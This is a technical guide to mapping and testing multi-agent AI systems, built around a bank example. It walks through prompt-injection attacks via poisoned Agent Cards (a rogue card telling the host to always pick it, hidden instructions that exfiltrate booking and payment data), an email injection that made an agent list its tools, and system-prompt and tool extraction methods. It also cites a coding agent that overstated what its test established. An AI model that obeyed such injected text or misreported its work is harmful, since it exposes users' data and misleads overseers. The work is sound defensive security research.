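Every line of B's card can be accurate without disclosing that Agent C, at the fraud firm, checks the payments. The skill description is true because B does have each payment checked for fraud. The card also correctly identifies the processor as the provider and lists the login service B uses. It has no dedicated field for C's role, and neither does the extended card, which has the same fields. The processor could mention C in the free-text description, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

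Operators can choose to reveal more through an optional traceability extension, described in Google's *A2A Extensions*, which returns a record of the agent's steps, including calls to tools and to other agents. If C also supported it, C's record could appear inside B's, and the bank would see the whole chain. But B writes its own record and could leave out a step. An agent can list its extensions under `capabilities`, so a tester can first check there for traceability support.

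### What B reveals while it works

Giving B a task can reveal things that are not on its card. If B pauses the task to ask for more information, its question may suggest what happens next. For example, a request for the customer's device number would point to a device-based fraud check. If B rejects the task, it has decided not to do it, perhaps because of a rule, whereas a failed task ended in an error.

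The pause for authorization, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, can reveal even more. B enters this state when it needs a credential or a person's approval to continue, and it must normally explain what it needs. One of the specification's examples is a token for calling another agent. C can also pause its task if it needs approval, and B can then pause its own and pass the request to A. The explanation that reaches the bank might name C.

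The output of a task, which A2A calls an artifact, can also contain clues. It may include files, web addresses and extra data about its origin. If B returned a fraud report stored on the fraud firm's domain, the address alone would suggest that another company was involved, but it would not show whether that company ran an agent or only stored the file.

Version 1.0 also added a request that lists tasks, whereas MCP removed its equivalent in 2026. B must return only the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. If the bank's tester sends the request with A's credentials, B should return the disputes that A has sent. It would be a serious finding if B also returned another bank's disputes. The tester should also record progress messages as they arrive, because B decides which ones to keep in a task's history. A client that loses its connection may miss some.

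The specification recommends that an agent identify the missing permission or invalid input in its error messages. But it should give the same answer for a task that does not exist and one the caller is not allowed to see. Otherwise, Ghumare warns, a caller can try task numbers and learn which are real. An error can also expose the systems behind an agent. If B reported that a request to the fraud firm had timed out, the tester would learn that the firm was involved.

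### Cards that mislead the agent reading them

A host agent often puts the text of several cards into its language model's input and asks the model to choose one. As with an MCP tool description, the model may treat this text as an instruction. Two security companies have demonstrated this.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a test by a consultant at SpiderLabs, the company's research team. He set up a host agent and four dummy agents on one computer: one for currency conversion, one for weather, one that repeated messages, and a rogue. The rogue's description included a claim that it could do everything well and an instruction to the host to always choose it. When he asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host's model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its written reasoning but chose the rogue.

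In a real system, the rogue agent would now have the user's request and could return a false exchange rate. LevelBlue imagines an attacker who breaks into one agent on the host's list and rewrites its card to attract work meant for the others. In the bank example, customers' disputes could go to that agent instead of to B.

The test consisted of one question to an unnamed model, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. It also leaves the cause unclear, because the rogue agent's description contained both an exaggerated claim and an order. Testing a second rogue card with only the claim would have shown whether the claim alone was enough.

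Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, describes an attack that steals data and then lets the task continue. Keysight simulated a hotel booking service in which the host agent could delegate tasks, send web requests and run Python code. The attack went through these steps:

1. The host collected the cards of its remote agents before any customer arrived. One card's description contained hidden instructions.
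2. A customer asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The host gave its model the request, all the stored cards and the list of available tools.
4. The model planned to send the full booking to an address controlled by the attacker, and only then to pass the task to the booking agent.
5. The host carried out both steps.

The customer could receive a normal booking and notice nothing. In this design the host's model reads every stored card for each request, so a poisoned card might work even if the host gives the task to a different agent. Keysight names no model and gives no success rate, and it sells a product that simulates this attack. Its account is useful for the steps it describes, but a bank cannot use it to estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed.

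### A survey of deployed cards

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million web domains for Agent Cards to find out what real cards contain. The domains came from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 310 unique, valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

The figure is a poor measure of how many A2A agents exist. The search could not find agents that clients reach only through private registries or direct configuration, and it may have missed cards on subdomains. The study's software also discarded any card that lacked one of the eight fields required in version 1.0. Cards written for version 0.3 had a single `url` field in place of `supportedInterfaces`, so a strict check would have rejected many of them.

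Two people independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious from its text alone. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, or 96.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. Of the 32 cards that at least one annotator called suspicious, both did so for only 22, so the boundary was less clear than the overall agreement suggests. After discussion, they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

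In the malicious card, emc2ai tells readers to make its agent, Einstein, their top recommendation for cryptocurrency tools. This instruction appears among ordinary marketing claims, and some people might consider it just aggressive advertising. None of the 310 cards appears to have contained an attempt to steal data like the one Keysight simulated. But the annotators judged only whether the text looked trustworthy and did not test the agents, so a dishonest agent with a modest card would also have been labelled benign.

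### How well SecCard detects manipulated cards

The same study presents SecCard, a program that examines a card before a host agent uses it. Its first layer checks that the required fields are present. The second applies fixed rules and adds up points for signs such as superlatives, invisible characters and skills unrelated to the agent's description. It classifies a card as malicious at 8 or more points and suspicious at 3 to 7. The third layer has a separate language model judge the card's main text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it should cause nothing worse than a wrong verdict.

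The published detection rates come from the judge alone. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not report how well the fixed rules perform or how much they add. The rules rated the emc2ai card suspicious, while judges rated it malicious.

The researchers tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, with suspicious and malicious cards counted together as untrusted. For the second, they chose 60 of the benign cards at random and made ten altered versions of each, one for every class of manipulation in the study. The table shows how many of the 600 altered cards GPT-5.5 detected, next to the lowest score by any judge:

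| Manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Gives the host's model direct orders | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | Exaggerates or invents performance claims | 100% | 17% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Tries to influence a security checker | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | Advertises false or misleading skills | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together | 98% | 25% |
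| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's purpose | 95% | 18% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or invisible characters | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Buries instructions in a mass of harmless text | 92% | 48% |
| URL pivot | Directs the host to a deceptive address | 93% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves out or contradicts information | 97% | 27% |

The third set consisted of 260 manipulated cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It contained no benign cards, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The next table gives the results for all three sets. A false alarm is a benign card that the judge called suspicious or malicious.

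| Judge | Untrusted real cards found (of 28) | False alarms on real cards (of 282) | Altered cards found (of 600) | False alarms on the 60 originals | Generated cards found (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
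| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The choice of judge matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 found every untrusted real card but also rejected almost half of the benign ones, which would make it impractical as an automatic filter. GPT-5.5 had the best results on manipulated cards, but on the real cards it missed 3 of the 28 untrusted ones and raised 14 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made only 7 errors on the real cards, compared with 17 for GPT-5.5, but missed almost a third of the manipulated ones. A bank's best choice would depend on how many attacks it expected and how much time its staff had to review rejected cards.

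The study's headline result, 97.0% detection with 1.7% false alarms, is probably too favourable. The 1.7% is one false alarm on 60 benign cards, and every judge had a lower false-alarm rate on those 60 than on the full set of 282 they came from. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 45.7% to 15.0%, too large a drop for random selection to explain easily. For GPT-5.5, the 5.0% rate on all 282 cards is a safer estimate.

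The scores for altered and generated cards use a stricter standard than those for real cards. If the researchers had designed a card to be malicious, the judge had to call it malicious, and "suspicious" counted as a miss. A host that blocked both "malicious" and "suspicious" cards would have stopped some of the attacks recorded as misses.

An attacker who knew how SecCard works could probably do better than these tests suggest. The judge reads only the first 6 kilobytes of the selected text. That is enough for over 95% of the real cards, but an attacker could put instructions after that point. The tests measure whether a judge recognises a manipulated card. They did not include a working host agent, so they do not show how often such a card would change what a host does.

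### What a signature proves

A valid signature on an agent card shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The content may still be false or unsafe for a language model to read.

Signing does help against some attacks. Ghumare describes one in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. The altered card would fail the signature check. So would the rewritten card in LevelBlue's scenario, unless the intruder could also reach the signing key. In both cases, the host has to reject unsigned cards, because an attacker could delete the signature.

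The host also needs a reliable source for the public key. An attacker could sign a false card with a new key and put the address of the matching public key in the signature's header. A host that trusted any address given there would consider the card valid. The bank can prevent this by getting the processor's public key in advance and accepting only that key for B.

But signing would not have stopped Keysight's attack if the malicious agent's owner had signed its card. The signature would have correctly identified the owner, and the hidden instructions would still have reached the host's model. Emc2ai could likewise sign its card without changing the text. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat signatures and content checks as complementary. Ghumare adds that after verifying a signature, a client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

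A signature on B's card also doesn't verify any particular request. Showing that agent A may act for a given customer, for example, requires separate proof of delegated authority. A host can limit the harm from a poisoned card, signed or not. Keysight's attack depended on a model that could send data to any web address, so a host that allowed requests only to approved addresses would have blocked the theft.

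## Questioning an agent that publishes no list

Many agents give outsiders neither a tool list nor an Agent Card. In the bank example, a tester without the bank's credentials cannot list the mail server's tools or see that agent B exists. The tester has only agent A's chat window and so must question A.

Interrogation returns the agent's description of itself, which can cover tools from every server its host uses, not just the one server that enumeration lists. But A's model may leave out tools, rename one or invent one that sounds plausible for a bank.

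### Finding agents that have only a chat window

The tester first has to find the agent. *Agentic Recon*, by the security company Zenity's research group, Zenity Labs, explains how the group searched for agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no programming. Each agent had a demonstration page whose web address combined an identifier for the customer's environment, a short prefix and the agent's name.

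All three parts of an address were often guessable. The researchers could work out the identifier of a company's default environment from its web domain. Many builders kept the default form of the prefix, which left three characters to guess (46,656 combinations of lower-case letters and digits). Builders also tended to choose obvious names. The researchers tried likely addresses automatically, and the platform's reply showed whether each agent was open to anyone, required a login, or did not exist.

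Zenity researchers Efrat and Ben Chaim located tens of thousands of agents in this way. Thousands of the agents they found on several platforms required no login, according to a summary of their conference talk, *Total Recon* (2026). Some agents, such as support assistants, have to be public, so Zenity Labs describes many of its findings as risk conditions, not vulnerabilities. But one agent disclosed a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. The researchers reported clear cases of exposure when they could find a suitable contact, which was not always possible.

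A tester can also find agents without guessing addresses. Companies often embed an agent's chat window in their websites. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* describes finding the agents behind these windows with search services that index links between sites. One search returned about 5,000 Copilot Studio demonstration pages. Builders who use OpenAI's Agent Builder host their agents themselves, so the researchers searched popular hosting services for names based on OpenAI's starter kits.

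The bank could use the same methods to find agents that its security team does not know about, since business staff often build agents outside the normal software process. It could also search its internal records. Microsoft (2026) describes ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio agents, such as missing logins and excessive privileges, and supplies queries that look for them in an organisation's Defender security records. Using both searches helps because an agent that one department built on another company's platform might be missing from the bank's records but visible on its website.

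Some agents have no chat window. For Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, researchers built a simplified copy of a customer service agent that Microsoft had showcased. The agent read every email sent to a shared inbox. The researchers sent an email with injected instructions to reply with a list of its tools, and the agent did so. They could check the list because they had configured the agent. It included the tools they had connected, among them one for sending email and one for reading customer records, as well as an internal search tool that Copilot Studio had added automatically. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025.

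### How Agent Interrogator works

SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), a paper by Michael Samson, introduces Agent Interrogator, an open-source program that automates this questioning. The program uses a language model of its own to analyse the target's replies and build a profile. A run of the current version goes through these steps:

1. The tester supplies a short piece of code that delivers a question to the target and returns the reply.
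2. The program asks the target about its broad capabilities and records each one.
3. For each capability, it asks which functions the target can call, what parameters they take and what they return.
4. It adapts its questions to the earlier replies and repeats the process.
5. It stops when a cycle produces no new or changed entries, or when it reaches a limit set by the tester.

Agent A might first answer that it can handle disputes and write to customers. A follow-up question about writing to customers could then get it to name `send_customer_mail` and its arguments. Asking about one capability at a time probably helps, because a model asked for everything at once tends to summarise.

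The stopping rule can end a run too early. If A gives the same short summary two cycles in a row, the program finds nothing new and stops, even if A has tools it has not mentioned.

#### Merging repeated descriptions

The version Samson tested sometimes recorded the same tool several times because it did not update an existing entry when a later reply contained more detail. According to the documentation for version 0.2.0 of *Agent Interrogator*, the program now avoids this by computing an identifier for each entry from a standardised form of its name and, for a function, also from its parameters and return type. If a later reply produces the same identifier, the program updates the existing entry, keeping the richer description and combining the parameter lists. A parameter stays required if any reply marked it as required.

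The identifiers also let a tester compare profiles from different runs or versions of an agent. If the bank updates A, the tester can immediately see any new function in the next profile.

Merging makes a profile tidier but not more accurate. If A once states by mistake that its mail tool requires a case number, that requirement stays in the profile even when every later reply contradicts it. A description may be richer only because the model invented details. A garbled name produces a different identifier, so it can still create a second entry for the same tool.

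The documented profile has no field for the question that produced an entry or for how many replies supported it, so testers also need to keep the conversations. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents from outside, attaches the relevant conversation turns to each finding and reports the total number of dialogues as a measure of testing effort.

#### Other programs that question agents

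The security company Giskard offers a similar test. Its *Internal Information Exposure* describes a Tool Extraction probe that systematically questions an agent to find its tools, functions and capabilities. Samson's program produces a profile for later tests, while Giskard classifies the disclosure itself as a security problem, because it exposes the agent's configuration and helps an attacker choose targets. A bank might reasonably let customers learn about A's mail tool but object to A revealing the tool's exact arguments. Giskard's description of the probe gives no detection rate to compare with Samson's.

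A probe in garak, an open-source scanner for language models, reads the agent's tools from a configuration file or, if they are missing there, asks the agent to list them. It then looks for weaknesses in each tool and tries to exploit them. When the list comes from the agent, the probe never tests a tool the agent leaves out, so an incomplete answer can make the agent look safer than it is.

### Samson's experiment

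Samson tested Agent Interrogator on three versions of Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a deliberately insecure banking assistant. The baseline version had two tools. The second also had Gmail tools, which it reached through an MCP server run by Zapier, a company that connects online services. The third had no tools and served as a control, to see whether the method would report tools that did not exist.

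He ran the program 20 times on each version, with GPT-4.1 as the interrogating model and a limit of five cycles per run.

| Version | Tool | Runs that found it (of 20) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Each of the two banking tools | 19 | 95% |
| With Gmail | First nine tools discovered | 20 | 100% |
| With Gmail | Remove a label from an email | 15 | 75% |
| With Gmail | Remove a label from a conversation | 11 | 55% |
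| With Gmail | Reply to an email | 9 | 45% |
| No tools | Any invented tool | 0 | 0% |

The best runs on the Gmail version found every tool. SANS Institute notes that the agent's fixed instructions did not document these tools. The model presumably identified them from descriptions that the software added automatically. A tester can therefore discover tools that the agent's developer never wrote about.

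One run on the baseline version missed both tools, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. In 3 of the 20 runs, the program also recorded a malformed entry called `checkGetUserTransactions`.

Samson attributes the lower rates for the last Gmail tools to the limit of five cycles, which it describes as too low for such a long list. This is plausible, but the reported results do not test it because they all use the same limit. If the limit was the cause, allowing ten cycles should raise the rates. The target's model may also have shortened its answers or treated the two label tools as one, and more cycles might not have corrected either problem.

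In 11 of the 20 runs, the program missed the tool for replying to an email, so a tester's profile would have lacked that function. Missing it matters more than missing a tool that removes a label, because a reply sends information to somebody outside.

The method invented no tools in 20 runs on the control, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if it invented a tool in 14% of runs, 20 runs without an invention would still occur about 5% of the time, so the experiment cannot rule out a rate that high. The control agent also had no tools, and a model with eight real mail tools in its input might be more likely to invent a ninth.

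All three targets were versions of one small agent built to be attacked, and nothing in the published results suggests that it tried to keep its tools secret. The figures could be quite different for a commercial agent with 60 tools and instructions not to discuss them.

### How many runs are enough

Repeating the interrogation helps with tools that appear only some of the time. Let *p* be the chance that one run finds a particular tool. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is

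1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the tool that replies to emails, *p* was 0.45. The chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%, in five runs and just over 99% in eight. For the tools found in 55% and 75% of runs, the chance in five runs is about 98% and 99.9%, respectively.

These results are uncertain because 0.45 is an estimate from 20 runs, nine of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 23% to 68%. At 23%, five runs would find the tool only about 73% of the time.

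Runs may also not be independent. Suppose A's host sometimes cuts a long tool list short, so that the mail tool reaches the model on only 45% of days. Five runs on the same day would then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of finding the tool would remain 45%. Runs can also be linked if A remembers earlier conversations and repeats its first answer. Starting new sessions on different days and rewording the questions reduces the problem. But if the bank has successfully instructed A never to mention a tool, *p* is zero and no number of runs will reveal it.

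In a real test, *p* is unknown because the tester has no complete list to compare with. Even so, if three tools each appear in only one of five runs, there are quite possibly others that have not appeared at all. A tool that appears in all five runs gives little evidence about whether others are missing.

### Agents that guess

Samson's program asked an agent without tools what it could do. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a user asks a model to use a tool when no suitable tool is available. The model passes if it says that none is available, and fails if it claims that the tool exists, tries to use it or answers the question without it. The paper's main claim is that improving a model's reasoning increases this kind of invention.

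The two tests use different kinds of question, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Asking A what its refund tool needs suggests that it has one, so an open question about what A can do is safer. The tester can also ask about a made-up tool. If A describes the made-up tool's arguments in detail, A's other answers need stronger confirmation.

Rephrasing a question exposes some guesses, but not those the model repeats consistently. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to question 41 commercial models about their system prompts, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and five of those named OpenAI. When the 11 were questioned further with different methods, six never named the right developer, two gave mixed answers, and three could be corrected with information about where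 the model was running. A model can probably be consistently wrong about its tools too.

#### What agreement between answers can show

Zheng and colleagues measure success by agreement between answers. They compare the results of repeating one questioning method and of using different methods, and accept an extraction if the average similarity is at least 0.7, where 1 means essentially the same meaning. By this measure, they succeeded with all 41 models.

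In tests with known prompts, agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. The text recovered from xAI's Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. The text recovered from a subagent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered from the software itself, and both versions contained the same restrictions on tools. This is good evidence that an agent's account of its instructions can be accurate.

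But it does not show that all 41 extractions were accurate, and the paper acknowledges that results can agree without being accurate. About 68% of the results contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. A developer who uses a model this way normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. A model without one could still give similar answers each time because of how it was trained to describe itself.

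Even comparing a reconstruction with the true text can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the real prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. One reconstruction told the agent to refuse to do these things, and another gave the correct task in different words. A common measure of shared wording scored the wrong reconstruction at 84 out of 100 and the correct one at 27. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, also scored the wrong one higher, at 97 to 87. A reconstruction of agent A's tool list could likewise score high despite a one-word error about whether A may approve refunds.

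### Agents that refuse or deny

An operator can tell an agent not to reveal its instructions or tools. Zheng and colleagues tested how well this works on four models with known system prompts. Without protection, the average similarity between the recovered and true prompts was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A detailed description of the questioning methods, with advice on how to respond, reduced the average to 0.587.

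An agent that refuses a question in one conversation may answer it later, and a refusal does not mean that the agent lacks the tool. The profile should record the question with the result "refused" and leave the capability marked as unknown.

Agents used in business may be harder to question than these results suggest. Li and colleagues collected 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to more than 4,000. The longer ones included tool descriptions, working procedures and safety rules. A simple extraction method became less accurate as the prompts became more complex. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool records, leaving only the final answer. Agent A probably has both a long prompt and a chat window that hides its tool calls.

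Like Samson's method, the researchers' improved method, ExtraHerO, starts with a general structure and fills it in section by section. On six agents that operate phone, web or desktop interfaces, it improved the accuracy of the recovered text by an average of 12.2% over earlier methods. Breaking a large question into smaller ones seems to help with system prompts as well as tools.

A false denial is harder to deal with than a refusal. The bank could instruct A to tell customers that it cannot send email, perhaps because staff want to approve each message first. A's answer would be clear and consistent, and the tester could not tell it from an honest answer by an agent without a mail tool. The tester therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation.

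### Checking an agent's account

A harmless test can provide evidence of the capability. The tester can open an invented dispute and ask A to send a summary to an address the tester controls. If the message arrives, its header may also show which mail system sent it. Even this small test has side effects, such as a new case in the bank's records, so the tester needs permission. If no message arrives, A may lack the tool, or the mail server may have rejected the address.

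The tester should look for the message itself rather than rely on A's statement that it sent one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, to test whether a software plugin would start. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt still hung. The agent had run a real test but claimed more than the test established. Agent A could do the same if its mail tool accepted a message for later delivery and A reported that the customer had received it.

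The owner's records are usually better evidence. If the bank cooperates, its tester can fetch the mail server's tool list with A's credentials and compare it with A's account. *Capability probing*, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term, compares an agent's actual abilities with its declared ones in this way and looks for undeclared tools. The comparison can have several results:

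| Server's tool list | A's account | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the tool | Includes it | A can probably call the tool | Make a harmless test call |
| Includes the tool | Omits it | A's answer was incomplete, or the bank told A to conceal the tool | Ask A to do a task that needs it |
| Omits the tool | Includes it | A invented it, or it comes from another server or the host | Look for past calls in the host's logs |
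| Omits the tool | Omits it | The tool may not exist, or both sources may be incomplete | Search the logs for unfamiliar tool names |

Ordinary logs can be incomplete or altered. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the program running the agent create a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time and a digital fingerprint of the input and output, and the signature reveals later changes to it. If A claims to have searched a customer's account but no receipt exists, A invented the call. If a receipt exists for a call A did not mention, A's report was incomplete.

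Receipts cover only calls made through that program, so they cannot reveal a tool that A has never used. A receipt for the mail tool also would not show what the mail server did after accepting the message.

These checks also cover only the agent being questioned. If A describes agent B as a tool for submitting disputes, the bank's receipts can confirm that A called B, but they don't list B's own tools. Agent Interrogator would record B as one more function because it does not yet question agents it finds behind the target.

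## Mapping agents behind other agents

The SANS Institute notes that Samson's program, *Agent Interrogator*, maps multi-agent systems only partly because it does not query the agents behind its target. The documentation for version 0.2.0 still lists querying those agents over A2A or MCP as work for future contributors.

Multi-hop discovery means finding the agents and tools behind the first agent, then those behind them, and so on. A tester can do this by hand with the methods already described, but the work grows quickly with each hop and errors accumulate.

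### Three routes to the next agent

The first route is to contact B directly. The tester finds B's address, fetches its Agent Card, logs in and questions it the same way they questioned A. If B's replies name C, the tester can look for C's card and repeat the process. This gives the clearest evidence because no other agent rewrites the answers. But B may offer a tester with a new account different skills from the ones it offers A.

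In relayed probing, the tester sends B questions through A. The tester doesn't need B's address or a login for it, but the method fails if A refuses or is unable to pass the questions on. If A can reach B only through a dispute form, a question about B's tools may not fit in the form. A could also answer the question without contacting B.

The third route is to read the owner's configuration and logs. The bank's records normally stop at its own boundary, but the processor's would show that B calls C, so the two companies could trace the chain from the bank through B to C only by combining their records.

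| Route | What the tester needs | What it can show in the bank example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | An address, a login and permission for each agent | B's card and B's own answers, then C's if the tester learns its address | At the first agent that refuses the tester |
| Relayed probing | A's chat window, and permission for every agent on the path | A's version of B's reply, which may mention C | Where an agent does not pass the question on |
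| Owner's records | The bank's cooperation | A's tools, its connection to B and the messages between them | At the bank's boundary, usually before C |

The routes work best together. For example, if the bank's log shows a message to an address that A never mentioned, the tester knows that A's description is incomplete.

### The recursive procedure

A tester can apply the same steps to each new agent. In plain pseudocode:

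```
queue    = [ (A, 0) ]          # an agent and its distance in hops
examined = empty set
graph    = empty graph

while queue is not empty:
    (agent, hops) = take the first entry from queue
    id = identifier of agent

    if id is in examined:
        continue                        # stops loops

    if agent is outside the test scope:
        mark it "not examined: no permission"
        continue

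    add id to examined

    for each connection found at agent:
        add an edge from agent to target
        label the edge declared, reported or observed
        store the evidence and the date
        if target is an agent and hops < limit:
            add (target, hops + 1) to queue
```

In the bank example, the search starts at A and finds the mail server and B. If the processor has given permission, the tester examines B next and finds the case database and C. If the fraud firm has not given permission, C stays in the graph as a name without a profile. That is still useful, because the bank now knows that a third company handles its customers' disputes.

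The tester checks for permission before contacting the new agent. If other agents relay the probes, this check has to cover every agent on the path, because A and B also process any question they relay to C.

With a queue, the tester examines all agents one hop away before any that are two hops away. If the tester followed one chain to its end first, an agent might appear to be three hops away when a shorter path existed, and the depth limit would stop the search there too early.

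#### Identifying agents

C might call B to get the details of a case. Without identifiers, the search would go back and forth between B and C until it reached the depth limit, and it would count B several times.

A name is a poor identifier because two companies may each run a "Dispute Agent". The address on the Agent Card, together with any `tenant` value, is a better one, although one agent can have several addresses. If the tester knows C only as "the fraud checker" from a reply, there is no address to compare, so C needs a provisional entry that the tester can merge with another later.

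A tester would need to change Agent Interrogator's identifiers before using them for this. If B and C each had a function for fetching a case, with the same name, parameters and return type, both functions would get the same identifier. Adding the owning agent's identifier to each would keep them separate.

#### Labelling connections

Each edge in the graph needs a label for the kind of evidence behind it. A *declared* connection appears in a configuration file, tool list or Agent Card. A *reported* connection appears in an agent's answer. An *observed* connection appears in a log or in the result of a test. An edge can have more than one label, as in this example:

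| From | To | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mail server | Declared, observed | A's settings, and a test message that arrived |
| A | B | Declared, observed | A's settings and the bank's log |
| B | Case database | Reported | B's answer, relayed by A |
| B | C | Reported | B's answer, relayed by A |

The last two rows could both be wrong. A tester who drew all four connections as identical lines would hide that from the bank.

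### What a search costs

Suppose the tester asks each agent 30 questions, each agent has three others behind it, and the search goes three hops deep. If no two agents share a subcontractor, the tester asks 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents a total of 40 × 30 = 1,200 questions.

Relaying the questions costs more, because a question for an agent three hops away also needs A and two agents in between. The table counts one invocation each time an agent on the path handles a question:

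| Hops from A | Agents | Questions | Invocations per question | Total invocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| 2 | 9 | 270 | 3 | 810 |
| 3 | 27 | 810 | 4 | 3,240 |
| Total | 40 | 1,200 | | 4,260 |

The estimate of 4,260 model invocations is low because an agent that relays a question usually has to run its model again to process the reply. If each agent on the way back does so, the total rises to 7,320. Even 4,260 invocations would take almost six hours if they ran one after another at five seconds each.

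About three quarters of the invocations come from the last hop. Limited to two hops, the search would cover 13 agents and take 390 questions and 1,020 invocations. A tester with a fixed budget might do better to examine two hops thoroughly than three hops once. Published cards and tool lists also reduce the number of questions needed, as does an identifier showing that two agents use the same subcontractor.

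### How errors accumulate

Recall is the share of existing things that a search finds. Suppose that recall is 90% at each step, so the tester has a 90% chance of finding any given connection from an agent it has examined. An agent three hops away appears in the graph only if the tester finds all three connections leading to it. If the chances are independent, that happens with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

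or about 73%. In the example with 40 agents, the tester would find about 20 of the 27 agents at the last hop and about 31 of all 40. One missed connection near A can remove a whole branch. If the tester misses one of the three agents directly behind A, the nine agents at the last hop that depend on it disappear too.

Questioning each agent twice, independently, would raise recall at each step to 99% and recall after three hops to about 97%, but it would take twice as many questions. The 90% recall for a single round was only an assumption. Samson's program found one tool in 45% of runs, and if every connection were that hard to find, a single search would reach only about 9% of the agents three hops away. The rate would be higher for agents reachable by more than one path.

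False entries can also spread. Suppose A's answer includes an agent that does not exist. A tester who tried to contact it directly would probably notice, because there would be nothing to connect to. With relayed probing, A's model might answer all 30 questions about the invented agent and invent three more agents behind it, which would add a detailed but fictitious branch to the graph.

### Who wrote a relayed answer

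A tester asks A to find out from B which company checks the payments, and A replies with the fraud firm's name. The name may have come from C, from B's configuration or from a document B had read. B's model may also have guessed it, or A's model may have guessed it without contacting B. The tester could see the same reply in the chat window in all of these cases.

The wording of a message can sometimes identify the agent that wrote it. In *WebWeaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict which agent had written a message from its content alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.98 on four sets of tasks, even though all agents within each test system used the same language model. The differences between their messages therefore came mainly from their instructions and roles.

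But the program learned from messages with known authors, which an outside tester would not have for B and C. It also received each message unedited, whereas in the bank example A's model writes the final reply and may remove most of B's style. The method would therefore be more useful to the bank, which can read B's messages before A rewrites them.

Logs give better evidence. The tester can put an invented reference number in a question and ask the bank to search the logged messages to B for it. If the number is there, the question left the bank. Only the processor's log can show whether the question then went to C. A missing number proves little, since A may have reworded the question. Without logs, the tester should record the whole answer as A's report.

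### The capability graph and attack paths

Multi-hop discovery produces a capability graph. Its nodes are agents, tools, servers, credentials and data stores, and its edges record which nodes can call, use or read which others. A list of each agent's tools would contain much of the same information, but a graph can be searched for paths. The bank could check, for example, whether any path leads from the public chat window to the permission to approve refunds.

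Security teams have for years used the program BloodHound to map permissions in company networks as a graph and find routes an intruder could take. Several newer tools apply the idea to agents. Agent Interrogator's documentation lists a similar graph as a forthcoming feature.

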